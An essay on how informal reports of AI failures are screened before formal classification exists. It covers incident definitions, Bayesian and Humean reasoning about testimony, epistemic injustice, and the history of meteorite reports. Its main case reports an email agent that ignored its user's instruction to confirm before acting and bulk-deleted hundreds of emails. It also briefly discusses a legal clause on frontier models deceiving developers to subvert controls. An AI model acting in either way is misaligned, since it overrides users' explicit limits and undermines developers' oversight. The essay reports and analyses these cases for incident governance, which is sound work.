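# How informal reports of AI failures are screened before formal classification exists

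## What counts as an informal report, and what classification is missing

An informal report of an AI failure is an account of misbehaviour that someone gives outside any mandatory or standardised procedure, such as a forum post, a screenshot, a support ticket or a letter of complaint. These reports often arrive before anyone has agreed what to call the behaviour they describe. Screening is the first decision about whether a report deserves further work. The person who makes it may be a developer, a regulator, a researcher or the editor of a database, and usually has very little information.

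An informal report can be as little as screenshots posted on social media. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, posted screenshots on X of her exchange with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that she had connected to her email. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post. She had told the agent to "confirm before acting", but it started clearing out her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condenses the earlier part of an agent's conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost in the process. When she confronted the agent, it replied that it had "bulk-trashed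 and archived hundreds of emails" without showing her a plan first.

Other users started judging the report the same day. PC Gamer quotes one who asked whether Yue had made a beginner's mistake. She agreed, saying she had grown overconfident after the set-up worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Another user pointed out that the word "stop" on its own aborts whatever the agent is doing. Yue's screenshots show several variants of a stop command, but never that word alone.

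A report that is useless to one reader can be valuable to another, because they have different questions. Suppose four people receive the screenshots. A support worker for the developer would want to know whether the problem is a bug, a known limit or a user's error. A clerk who handles complaints for a regulator would first check whether the office has any power over email agents. A researcher who studies how agents lose instructions might want the post for the mechanism, even if every email turned out to be safe. A database editor needs an event, a system and a harm to record.

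### Why screening comes first

Screening is the decision to investigate a report, admit it to a record, hold it, or dismiss it. Verification is finding out whether the failure happened as described, by reading logs, reproducing the failure, or finding corroboration, which is support from a source independent of the first report. The agent's apology does not corroborate Yue's account in this sense, because it appears in the same screenshots, and anyone who could fake the rest could also fake the apology. Classification assigns the report to an agreed category of failure, cause or harm.

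Screening comes before the other two because they need material that an informal report rarely contains. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent failures into system factors (training, system prompts, the code that connects the model to its tools), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools to tell these causes apart. Public reports usually leave these materials out, partly because an agent's chain of thought or browser history can be sensitive. The failure in Yue's post could have come from the code that performs compaction (a system factor), a task too big for the set-up (a contextual factor) or the agent's handling of what remained after compaction (a cognitive error).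 Nobody can tell which from screenshots, so someone first has to decide that the logs are worth requesting.

Sometimes the receiving office asks whether a report fits one of its categories before asking whether it matters. Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection* describes this problem in US financial crime reporting. Banks had to file a highly structured report on any cash transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. A later amendment added the Suspicious Activity Report, which has free-text fields with room for pages of background. These reports are messier and harder to analyse, but much better for catching new kinds of crime. Frase and Dixon expect a similar tradeoff in AI. They class social media posts as "citizen reporting", which they consider more likely than mandatory or voluntary reporting to catch a novel harm, but also less consistent.

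A screener can reject a report of something that did happen (false dismissal) or accept as real a report that is faked, mistaken or misread (false acceptance). Yue's post could have led to either error. A reader who stopped at the beginner's mistake would have dismissed a real case of an agent losing a safety instruction. Someone who took "deleting" at face value might have recorded a permanent loss, although an owner can usually recover mail from the trash or an archive.

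Refusing all informal reports would prevent false acceptances but miss many real failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The paper adds that some harms are so diffuse that developers will hear of them only from the people affected.

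A holding category lets staff keep a report, in searchable form, without having to accept or reject it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, has something close to this. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) tells editors who are unsure whether a report describes a new event to preserve it and ask for editorial review rather than guess. The database also keeps "issues", which are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Issues are only partly a holding category, because an editor who files one has already decided that the material does not, for now, amount to an incident.

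### What is missing

Several official definitions of an AI incident exist. According to Sidhu and colleagues, however, the field lacks a standardised classification system, which makes it hard to compare triage between providers, sectors or countries. It also lacks a widely adopted system for collecting near misses, such as mature high-risk industries have. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds no operational criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling. "Before formal classification exists" therefore means that several bodies have each set their own definition, and no common scheme covers the cases that fall between them.

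Four of these boundaries matter most for screening.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of the laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these a "hazard". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident.

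The two legal definitions are narrower. The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in four alternative ways (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Three require harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury after loss of control. The fourth concerns deception and does not require harm.

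| Definition | Does it cover a near miss? | Does it cover deceptive behaviour without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Only as part of a near harm; otherwise an issue at most |
| OECD, "incident" | No; a near miss is a hazard | No; a hazard, if harm could plausibly follow |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | No, unless it breaches a fundamental-rights obligation |
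| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | No | Yes, if a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk |

The sources disagree about what a near miss is, which the first column does not show. Atherton and McGregor count a dangerously behaving robot as a near harm when a nearby worker cuts the power. They usually do not count it if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. Perset and Aranda do not make this distinction. They count any event that could have led to an incident as a near miss, and therefore as a hazard. The OECD can therefore classify as hazards, though not as incidents, some reports that the database would file as issues or leave out.

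California's deception clause is narrow. It applies only when a frontier model, meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, deceives its developer outside any evaluation designed to draw the behaviour out. The model must also materially increase catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Ordinary users would seldom see any of this, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's amended RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

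### One report under four definitions

The AI Incident Database did admit Yue's report. An editor created *Incident 1542* (2026) on 18 June, almost four months after the post, based on one Business Insider article. Its cautious title states that the agent "Reportedly Tried to Delete" her emails. The editor didn't have to decide whether the attempt succeeded, because the database's definition covers both outcomes. If the emails were lost, there was harm, and if Yue reached the Mac mini in time, her run across the room was the outside intervention that makes the event a near harm.

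Under the OECD definition, the category also depends on whether the emails were lost. The case is an incident if they were and if hundreds of emails count as property, but a hazard if the deletion was stopped in time or fully undone. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, which collects cases from the press automatically, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. It finds realised harm to property, in an explanation marked "AI generated". One collection therefore records an attempted deletion and the other a completed one, though both rely on what a single user posted.

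The report would not fit a category in European law. Harm to hundreds of emails in one person's inbox hardly amounts to serious harm to property. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act also places the reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems, and a personal mail assistant would not ordinarily be one. The post doesn't describe a critical safety incident under California law either, because nobody died or was injured, and the agent admitted what it had done when asked rather than hiding it.

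Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the agent had replied that it had stopped but carried on deleting, and Yue had then recovered everything from a backup, the database could still record a near harm and the OECD a hazard. The California clause would not apply, because the agent misled a user and not its developer. If a model behaved the same way inside a company that trains frontier models, concealing its actions from the company's monitoring and materially raising catastrophic risk without hurting anyone, that would be a critical safety incident in California. The database would probably record it as an issue. In Europe it would fall outside the definition of a serious incident unless it breached a fundamental-rights obligation. The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, but the European Commission's draft guidance on serious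 incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover that duty, even though it aims to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible.

People who agree that something is an incident may still disagree about how many incidents it is. Five days after its entry on Yue, the OECD's monitor added another entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), which combines deleted emails and hard-drive data with a vulnerability that let malicious websites take over the agent. Sidhu and colleagues include among their open problems when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

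### Several taxonomies, none complete

Once a report is in a database, editors can classify it using one of several taxonomies. Some classify why the failure occurred. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Others classify the harm, such as the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which separates tangible from intangible harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one taxonomy of each kind. The AI Incident Database hosts all of these on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the full database.

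They worry less about rival taxonomies than about rival definitions, with good reason. Definitions determine legal obligations, so rival ones cause friction that someone must eventually resolve, whereas rival taxonomies can classify different aspects of the same record. Yue's case could have a harm label for lost data and only a "potential" cause label for compaction, without contradiction. Aging is a harder problem for taxonomies. A taxonomy based on AI methods that preceded the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", and each revision to fix that makes old and new records harder to compare.

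## How much a report should be believed, and when to act on it

Taxonomies are used only after someone has accepted a report. Before that, a screener has to judge a stranger's description of something unusual, with almost no other evidence. Philosophers have worked on this problem since at least the eighteenth century, mostly by arguing about miracles. Their work helps a screener estimate how likely a report is to be true. Whether that is likely enough to act on is a separate question, which depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false report or ignoring a true one.

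### Hume and the extraordinary claim

In *Of Miracles*, first published in 1748, David Hume (1910) argued that people trust testimony only because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something rarely or never observed before, people's experience that witnesses are usually right has to be weighed against their experience that such things rarely or never happen. Hume's maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that the speaker was lying or mistaken, or that the man had revived, and he would reject whichever was the greater miracle.

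AI failures are rarely miraculous, and Hume had a milder category for events that are merely unlike anything a person has seen. His example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" in needing very strong testimony, since he had only known a warm climate. But the prince was wrong, and his experience of water in warm weather told him very little about water in the cold. Summer Yue was in a similar position, since weeks without trouble on a small test inbox told her little about a large one.

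Philosophers still disagree about how strong Hume meant his argument against miracles to be. Rockwood's *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles* describes one interpretation in which the rarity of miracles is strong evidence against them, though better testimony could outweigh it, and another in which the constancy of past experience is decisive. Only the weaker version is useful for screening, because someone who treats past experience as decisive will never learn from a report of something new.

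The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea in 1979 as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Sagan didn't define "extraordinary", and Deming argues in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) that people have since used the slogan against claims that are merely new. One example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid hit North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Sediments from that date contain glass spherules, extra iridium and burnt material, but two critics still called it an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Deming would reserve the word for claims that a huge number of observations directly contradict. The claim that a stone hung in the air would be extraordinary, because people have watched so many stones fall. Those observations never contradicted the claim that a machine could fly, since stones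 have no engines or wings.

By this standard, few reports of AI failures are extraordinary. A million uneventful sessions with an agent directly contradict a report only if they involved the same version, tools and kind of task. Still, never having seen such a failure is some reason to doubt a report of it, and Deming goes too far on this point. A claim can be improbable without any direct evidence against it, for instance if most reports of that kind have turned out to be user error. He also holds that a million contrary observations call for a million and one favourable ones, but observations are not all equally reliable, and one witness who is almost never wrong can outweigh a great many of them.

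### The same argument in odds

Bayes' rule allows for both of these points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* gives it in a form that suits testimony:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

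Hume's maxim follows as a special case. If an event is rare and would almost certainly produce a report if it happened, the odds that it happened, given a report, are roughly the event's prior probability divided by the probability of a false report. Belief is then reasonable when the event was more likely beforehand than a false report of it. Scholars dispute whether Hume meant this. George Campbell, replying to Hume in 1762, thought the maxim trivial. Peter Millican takes it to be about kinds of testimony, each with its own typical rate of falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, following the logician John Venn, that even one person's word is more reliable on some subjects than on others. A screener can start from how often anonymous screenshots have proved false, but should adjust that estimate when the particular screenshot gives a reason to.

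In a hypothetical example, a screener thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent sometimes deletes files after its user tells it to stop. The screener then receives a screenshot that is 20 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One screenshot | 20 to 99 | about 17% |
| The screenshot and a repost of it | 20 to 99, or barely more | about 17% |
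| Two independent reports of equal strength | 400 to 99 | about 80% |

The repost adds almost no evidence that the failure happened (its Bayes factor is close to 1), because people would share the screenshot about as readily if it were fake.

A factor of 20 is high for a popular product. Suppose a million people use the agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of posting a fake or mistaken screenshot of this failure. Even if the failure never happens, there is about a 63% chance that at least one such screenshot appears. A screenshot is therefore at most 1.6 times more likely to appear if the failure is real, so its existence alone raises the probability that the failure is real from 1% to less than 2%. To justify a factor like 20, the screenshot must have some feature that false ones rarely have.

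Specific detail can make an improbable report believable. Richard Price, a contemporary critic of Hume, used lotteries to argue that people are right to believe very improbable things on slight testimony. Suppose a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that ticket 79 won, out of a thousand. The chance of that was one in a thousand before the draw, but the report is 90% likely to be true, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers and would rarely have picked 79. The argument fails if the witness had a bet on 79. A report of a dramatic deletion is a bit like a report from that witness, because a dramatic deletion is what a faker would choose to invent. A dull error code that nobody has published is more like the ticket number, because a faker would be unlikely to come up with it.

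When reports are independent, their factors multiply. The mathematician Charles Babbage concluded in 1837 that enough independent witnesses who tell the truth more often than not can outweigh the improbability of any miracle. His argument depends heavily on their independence. Ahmed, whose 2015 article the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argued that even witnesses who have never conferred lack the independence Babbage needed. He conceded that many witnesses can still prevail, provided that the value of each additional one does not shrink to nothing too quickly. With AI products, the product itself is often the source of error that users share. If an interface displays "deleted" when it has only archived a file, it will mislead every user in the same way. Suppose this possibility cuts the second report's factor from 20 to 3. The two reports together then raise the probability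 to about 38%, less than half of what it would be if they were independent.

### How probable is probable enough

Let p be the probability that a report is true, C_false the cost of acting on a false report, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

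p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a wasted investigation does 1 unit of harm and a missed failure does 20. Investigation is worthwhile when the probability that the report is true is above 1/21, or about 5%. If publishing a false accusation as established fact does 4 units of harm and leaving a true one unpublished does 1, publication needs a probability of at least 80%. The single screenshot, at about 17%, is therefore worth investigating but not yet publishing. The second independent report raises the probability to just above 80%, which is enough to publish.

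Screeners make mistakes when they ask whether a report is "credible" without saying for what purpose. If a report must be 80% likely to be true before anyone opens a file, they will dismiss some that deserved a few hours' work. They will also publish claims that are probably false if they treat 5% as enough for every purpose.

The decision to investigate is also much less sensitive to a bad guess about the starting probability. With the same screenshot and costs, investigating remains worthwhile unless that probability was below about 0.25%. The decision to publish doesn't have that margin for error, because if the starting probability was 0.5% rather than 1%, two independent reports raise it to only 67%.

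The formula omits the staff time an investigation takes even when the report is true, so C_miss should be the loss that an investigation would prevent, minus the value of that time. C_miss is smaller still if the investigation might fail to find a real fault. An office with more worthwhile reports than investigators must also rank them, and a report that is unlikely to be true can come first if the possible harm is great enough. Two honest screeners may agree on p but disagree about what to do, because a false accusation harms the developer while a missed failure mostly harms its users.

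Investigating a false report can still be useful, because a documented refutation can help the next office that receives the same screenshot. Hume tells of Alexander, a false prophet who began his fraud among the uneducated people of Paphlagonia and eventually gained the attention of the emperor Marcus Aurelius. Hume complained that learned people are usually content to laugh at such stories without collecting the facts that would refute them.

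### Why keep a report that does not merit action

Now suppose the failure's prior probability is ten times lower, at 0.1%. One screenshot with a factor of 20 raises this to about 2%, too low to justify an investigation. If the screener deletes it, a second, equally strong independent report starts from 0.1% again and also ends at 2%. Any number of good reports could be rejected this way. If the screener has kept the screenshot, the second report raises the probability to about 29%, far above the threshold.

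The benefit depends on how likely the second report is. Suppose another independent report has a 50% chance of arriving within a month if the failure is real, and a 2.5% chance if it is not. A screener who has one screenshot, and a 2% probability that the failure is real, can then compare three policies using the earlier costs of 1 and 20.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Investigate now | 0.98 |
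| Dismiss for good | 0.39 |
| Hold, and investigate if a second report arrives | 0.22 |

Holding the report is the best choice as long as storing and searching the file takes less than about 0.17 units. If the failure is real and harm continues during the month, the harm from waiting has to exceed about 17 of the 20 units before dismissal is as good as holding. When the possible harm is much greater, investigating immediately can be better than either.

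In this case, a month without a second report lowers the probability that the failure is real from 2% to about 1%, because half of all real failures would have produced a second report in that time. If only one in twenty would have, the lack of one would barely change the probability. Assuming that everyone who saw the failure would have reported it is what the sociologist Ron Westrum called the fallacy of complete reporting.

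### What the usual criteria are worth

In 1697 Charles Leslie, a defender of Christian miracles, proposed four criteria for believing a report, including that people could judge the event with their own senses and that it happened in public. He held that an event which met all four was certain, though he accepted that a true event might fail them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such lists leave out evidence against the event, such as how improbable it was to begin with. Screeners can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting every report that fails one of the criteria. A criterion is useful only to the extent that true reports meet it more often than false ones, and the same applies to any scoring rubric for public posts.

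Reproducibility is probably the most respected of these criteria, but it works badly when a system's outputs vary from run to run. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can succeed many times and then fail. If a real failure occurs in 1% of runs, someone who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Twenty clean runs should lower the 17% from the example only to about 14%, and it takes around 300 to bring it back down to 1%. Those runs also have to match the original in version, tools and length of conversation, which is Deming's point about exact counter-evidence. This may be easy for a chatbot, but few people want to rebuild a large inbox 300 times. A successful reproduction shows that the system can fail in this way, but not that it did so on the day the user described.

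Logs are better evidence than screenshots when someone other than the reporter kept them, but most users can't get them. If honest and dishonest reporters are equally unable to supply logs, the absence of logs has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not count against the report. A developer can use its logs to refute a report, but only if they cover the part of the system that allegedly failed. Logs of what a model wrote, for example, may not record what an email server then did.

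A plausible mechanism mostly affects how probable a failure seems before the report arrives. Compaction makes Yue's account easier to believe because it explains how an agent could lose an instruction. A screener who starts at a probability of 0.1% because no known mechanism exists, and then marks the report down for not giving one, has penalised it twice for the same gap. Requiring a mechanism also won't stop a well-informed faker, who will supply one, and it works worst for new kinds of failure. Many scientists doubted meteorites, for example, partly because they couldn't see how stones would fall from the sky.

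The number of reports is a poor guide to how many are independent. The two database entries on Yue's inbox, for example, count as one report. It helps to ask whether the second person would have reported the failure without the first report. The answer is more likely to be yes for reports made before a story spreads than for those made after, when thousands of people are looking for the same behaviour. Later reports can still be true, but they are easier to explain if the story is false.

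Hume listed a personal interest in the matter among the things that weaken a witness's testimony, along with doubtful character, hesitation and too much vehemence. He also noticed that people will spread a false story even with little to gain, because they enjoy being first with the news. His example is country towns, where neighbours spread rumours of a marriage between any two young people of equal rank who have been seen together twice. So someone reporting an AI failure nearly always has a possible motive to fake it, such as attention, a refund, a grudge or a rival product, and a developer that denies the report has a motive too. A motive to fake should reduce the Bayes factor, but rarely to 1. If the screener cuts the screenshot's factor from 20 to 5, the probability is 4.8%, which is still on the threshold for investigation.

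A screener can also consider the reporter's standing. Hume wanted witnesses with good sense, education and a reputation to lose. Yue had all three, and making up a story about her own inbox would have badly damaged her reputation. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains, trustworthiness involves both competence and sincerity, and a job title may be a guide to neither. An accountant who knows nothing about language models can still tell that an agent has changed her figures, though she may be wrong about why. A screener who rejects her account because her explanation is poor has confused her ability to observe the failure with her ability to explain it.

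### Disbelieved reporters and failures without a name

Standing is also the criterion most open to prejudice. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the title phrase for cases where a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father dismisses her with "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." But Marge had evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Ripley had the rings Dickie had told her he would never take off. Fricker thinks the father may have meant well and may not have noticed that he was using Marge's sex to silence her. He still lost the chance to learn the truth, and he wronged her as someone with knowledge to give.

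In terms of the odds, he gave her testimony too small a Bayes factor. If a screener's prejudice turns a factor of 20 into a factor of 2, the probability in the first example drops from 17% to 2%, and nobody investigates. The error can be hard to catch afterwards because the rest of the reasoning may be sound.

Fricker's account allows screeners to use generalisations about reporters. She holds that hearers need social stereotypes as a quick guide to credibility, and that relying on them can be entirely proper if they are not misleading. Asking whether Yue had made a beginner's mistake was not in itself an injustice, since experience with a tool is relevant to whether someone has misused it. It would have become an injustice if prejudice about who she was had kept the questioner from accepting a good answer.

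Honest error is another exception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are worse at abstract thought. Nothing he sees there contradicts this, so he is mistaken but not irrational. If he still believes it after studying alongside capable women at university, he no longer has that excuse. The same exception could cover a screener who has learned from past cases that a certain group's reports are usually wrong. But his excuse is weaker if he has never investigated a sample of the reports he rejected, because he has then kept himself from seeing evidence against his belief.

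Fricker's critics have also objected that she concentrates on people who get too little credibility, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the criticism as effective. The objection is especially relevant to a screening office because time for investigating reports is limited, even though credibility is not. If a famous reporter gets more credibility than the evidence supports, the office spends hours on that report while someone else's waits.

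Good intentions don't reliably keep stereotypes out of screening, since Fricker argues that people can act on shared stereotypes even when they reject them. Hiding the reporter's name during the first reading would reduce some of this bias. It would also hide real information about the reporter's competence, so a screener might do better to judge the content first and consider the reporter afterwards.

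Fricker's second concept, hermeneutical injustice, concerns what a reporter is able to say. *Replies to critics* (Fricker, 2008) places it at an earlier stage than testimonial injustice, when a gap in shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their experience. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, women who had it could not describe it as a medical condition, and husbands, friends and doctors were suspicious of what they did describe.

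A user who has never heard of compaction can only report that the agent "forgot" or "ignored" her. Many harmless causes, such as an ambiguous instruction, could produce the same report, so it is weaker evidence than one that names the fault. Even an unprejudiced screener who reasons correctly will give it a low probability of describing a real failure. It helps to ask the user what she typed and what the agent did, in order, and to keep her own words on file so that someone can reread them once the failure has a name.

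It is less clear that such a gap is an injustice. New technology regularly does things that nobody, including its developers, has a word for, and a gap that affects everyone equally is just ignorance. Fricker's definition requires an unfair disadvantage, and the usual examples involve prejudice built into the way a society interprets experience. The case for calling the gap an injustice is stronger when a group of users has long described a problem and the people who write the categories have never consulted them. *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) clarifies and narrows both concepts and answers some of Fricker's critics. She now also separates discriminatory injustices, such as these two, from distributive ones, where people get an unfair share of information or other goods that knowledge depends on. A user who cannot see the logs of her own session may have a distributive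 complaint even if the screener believes her report.

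## Reports that science first rejected, rightly and wrongly

Eighteenth-century Europeans who saw a stone fall from the sky called it a "thunderstone". The name made their reports harder to believe, because scientists had already shown that most objects called thunderstones had never fallen. *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (Westrum, 1978, *Social Studies of Science*) describes how scientists dismissed these reports and later came to accept them. Westrum argues that scientists dismissed them partly because falling stones seemed physically implausible, and partly because they made mistaken assumptions about how reports reach them.

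### The stone from Lucé

Many people thought thunderstones had supernatural powers. Norwegian peasants, for example, used them to help women in labour. Scientists of the time explained most of the stones correctly. Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, identifies them as belemnite fossils, sharks' teeth, lumps of pyrite and prehistoric axe heads. Westrum recounts that one scientist sorted them into fossils, ancient tools and puzzling stones that looked like pyrite with a black crust, which he left for the chemists. He was right about the fossils and the tools, but some of the black-crusted stones were meteorites.

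On 13 September 1768, harvesters at Lucé in north-western France heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss, then saw a stone plunge into a field. The stone was too hot to pick up. The abbé Charles Bachelay sent a piece to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, which asked three chemists to examine it, the most junior being Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier. They measured 55.5% "vitrifiable earth", 36% iron and 8.5% sulphur, and concluded that the stone was a pyrite-rich sandstone that lightning had struck where it lay. They thought the heat had melted the surface but had passed too quickly to reach the inside.

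This explanation accounted for the crust, the heat and the thunderclaps, but not for the clear sky or the harvesters seeing the stone fall. The chemists then received a similar-looking stone from Normandy, and took the resemblance to mean that lightning is more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite. A third stone, from Artois, was nearly identical to the other two. Three similar stones from three provinces were good corroboration that something unusual had happened, but the lightning theory could explain any number of such stones.

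Historians differ on how firmly the Academy rejected the stones. Westrum dates a formal rejection to 1772 and thinks people took it as the verdict of science itself. Marvin found that the Academy's own history, published the same year, was more cautious. In a note on "Three Curious Events of the Same Kind", the Academy denied having concluded that thunder produced the stones and invited physicists to send in anything new. This put the reports in something like a holding category, but the Academy did very little about them until the last years of the controversy. When the English writer Edward King discussed the case in 1796, he remembered only the part about lightning.

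The Academy treated fireballs differently from fallen stones. When a fireball crossed Paris in July 1771 and exploded over Melun, the Academy commissioned an inquiry from Jean-Baptiste Le Roy, who never doubted that the event was real. Westrum explains that savants saw fireballs too, because a fireball is visible over thousands of square miles, whereas stones land in a small area where the only witnesses are likely to be whoever was working there. He calls the failure to link fireballs with fallen stones very serious, but Marvin says the Academy had no basis for making the link at the time.

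### Ridicule

Even a report with many witnesses could be rejected. In July 1790, stones fell on several villages around Barbotan in southern France after a fireball exploded. Jean Saint-Amans, a professor at Agen, was amused by the story and asked for an official statement, apparently not expecting to get one. He received a legal document, signed by the mayor, which said that at least 300 citizens had seen the fall. Saint-Amans's friend Pierre Bertholon published the document in his journal as an example of popular credulity and called the event "physically impossible".

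Another French journal, *La Décade*, had a better argument in 1796. It suggested that a fireball stuns the people who see it, so they all think it burst nearby. They then go looking, find a blackish stone, and decide that it has just fallen. If the story spreads, the whole country will search and find thousands of stones. This is a sensible account of how false reports multiply, and it was probably true of some stones. But the editors had not compared the stones from Barbotan with the local rock, which would have shown whether it was true of the Barbotan stones.

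Fear of ridicule also kept some reports from being published at the time. Domenico Tata, a professor in Naples, obtained a stone that five shepherds had reportedly seen fall in Calabria in 1755, along with a notarised account. He meant to publish the account, but friends warned him that savants would laugh at him and that "half-savants" would be worse. He put the stone in a public library, where it began to crumble and then vanished. Tata told the story in 1794. Specialists today class the stone as doubtful because none of it is left to test.

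Andreas Stütz, a curator in Vienna, handled such a report well despite his scepticism. In 1790 he compared a stone from Eichstädt in Bavaria with a 71-pound mass of iron from Hraschina in Croatia. Seven witnesses from widely separated places had testified under oath about the 1751 fireball at Hraschina. Stütz thought it would be "unpardonable" to believe that iron fell from heaven, and proposed that lightning had produced the metal on the ground. But he also thought that the witnesses had no reason to agree on a lie and that their accounts had some real basis. He published the testimony in full and preserved both specimens, so his mistake about the cause did little damage.

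### From Chladni's book to L'Aigle

Ernst Chladni was the first person to collect the reports systematically. He was a German physicist who had trained as a lawyer and made his name in acoustics. The physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg suggested to him that fireballs might come from outside the atmosphere. Chladni then spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen, where he found, among other things, Stütz's paper. His 1794 book described 18 witnessed falls of stone or iron. He judged that the witnesses were telling the truth because their accounts were so alike from century to century. He also argued that the stones caused the fireballs, and that both came from space.

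Chladni had never seen a fall or examined a meteorite when he wrote the book. He thought that the falling masses melted and swelled enormously, and he included a mass of iron from Aachen that later proved to be man-made. German reviewers objected to his physics and to his use of what they considered folk tales. In September 1794 a colleague sent a copy to Sir Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society in London, with an enthusiastic letter. Banks wrote "Thanks for books" on the letter, and the copy seems to have gone unread for two years.

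Two months after the book appeared, on 16 June 1794, hundreds of stones fell near Siena, a university city with many educated residents and foreign visitors. Marvin reports that nobody in Italy disputed afterwards that stones had fallen. The Italians argued about the cause, and some blamed Vesuvius, which had erupted 18 hours earlier but was more than 200 miles away. English tourists paid so much for the stones that local people began selling fakes. According to *Siena, 1794*, the first notice of the fall in a Berlin paper came only in 1796.

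Banks changed his mind gradually. When he forwarded a letter about Siena from an English bishop who lived there, he suggested the old man was telling tall tales. He later saw a 56-pound stone on show in London that had fallen in Yorkshire in December 1795, and noticed it resembled the Siena stones. Early in 1799 he received a description of similar stones from Benares in India. Banks then gave his samples to a young chemist, Edward Howard, to analyse.

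Howard found three earlier published analyses of such bodies by chemists, who had concluded each time that the object had not fallen from the sky. He and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon examined four stones, from Italy, Yorkshire, Bohemia and India, and several masses of iron. The stones were much like one another and unlike any known rock. Howard also found nickel in both the irons and the metal grains inside the stones, which linked the stones to the irons. He published in February 1802, and some leading scientists in England, France and Germany accepted that stones fell from the sky.

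Saint-Amans was one of those who reconsidered. He compared the stones from Barbotan, which he had laughed at eleven years before, with the descriptions in an article about Howard's work, and they appeared identical. He wrote that this did not quite convince him, but that one should suspend judgement even on a report that seems absurd. He could make the comparison only because someone in Barbotan had sent a sample with the document.

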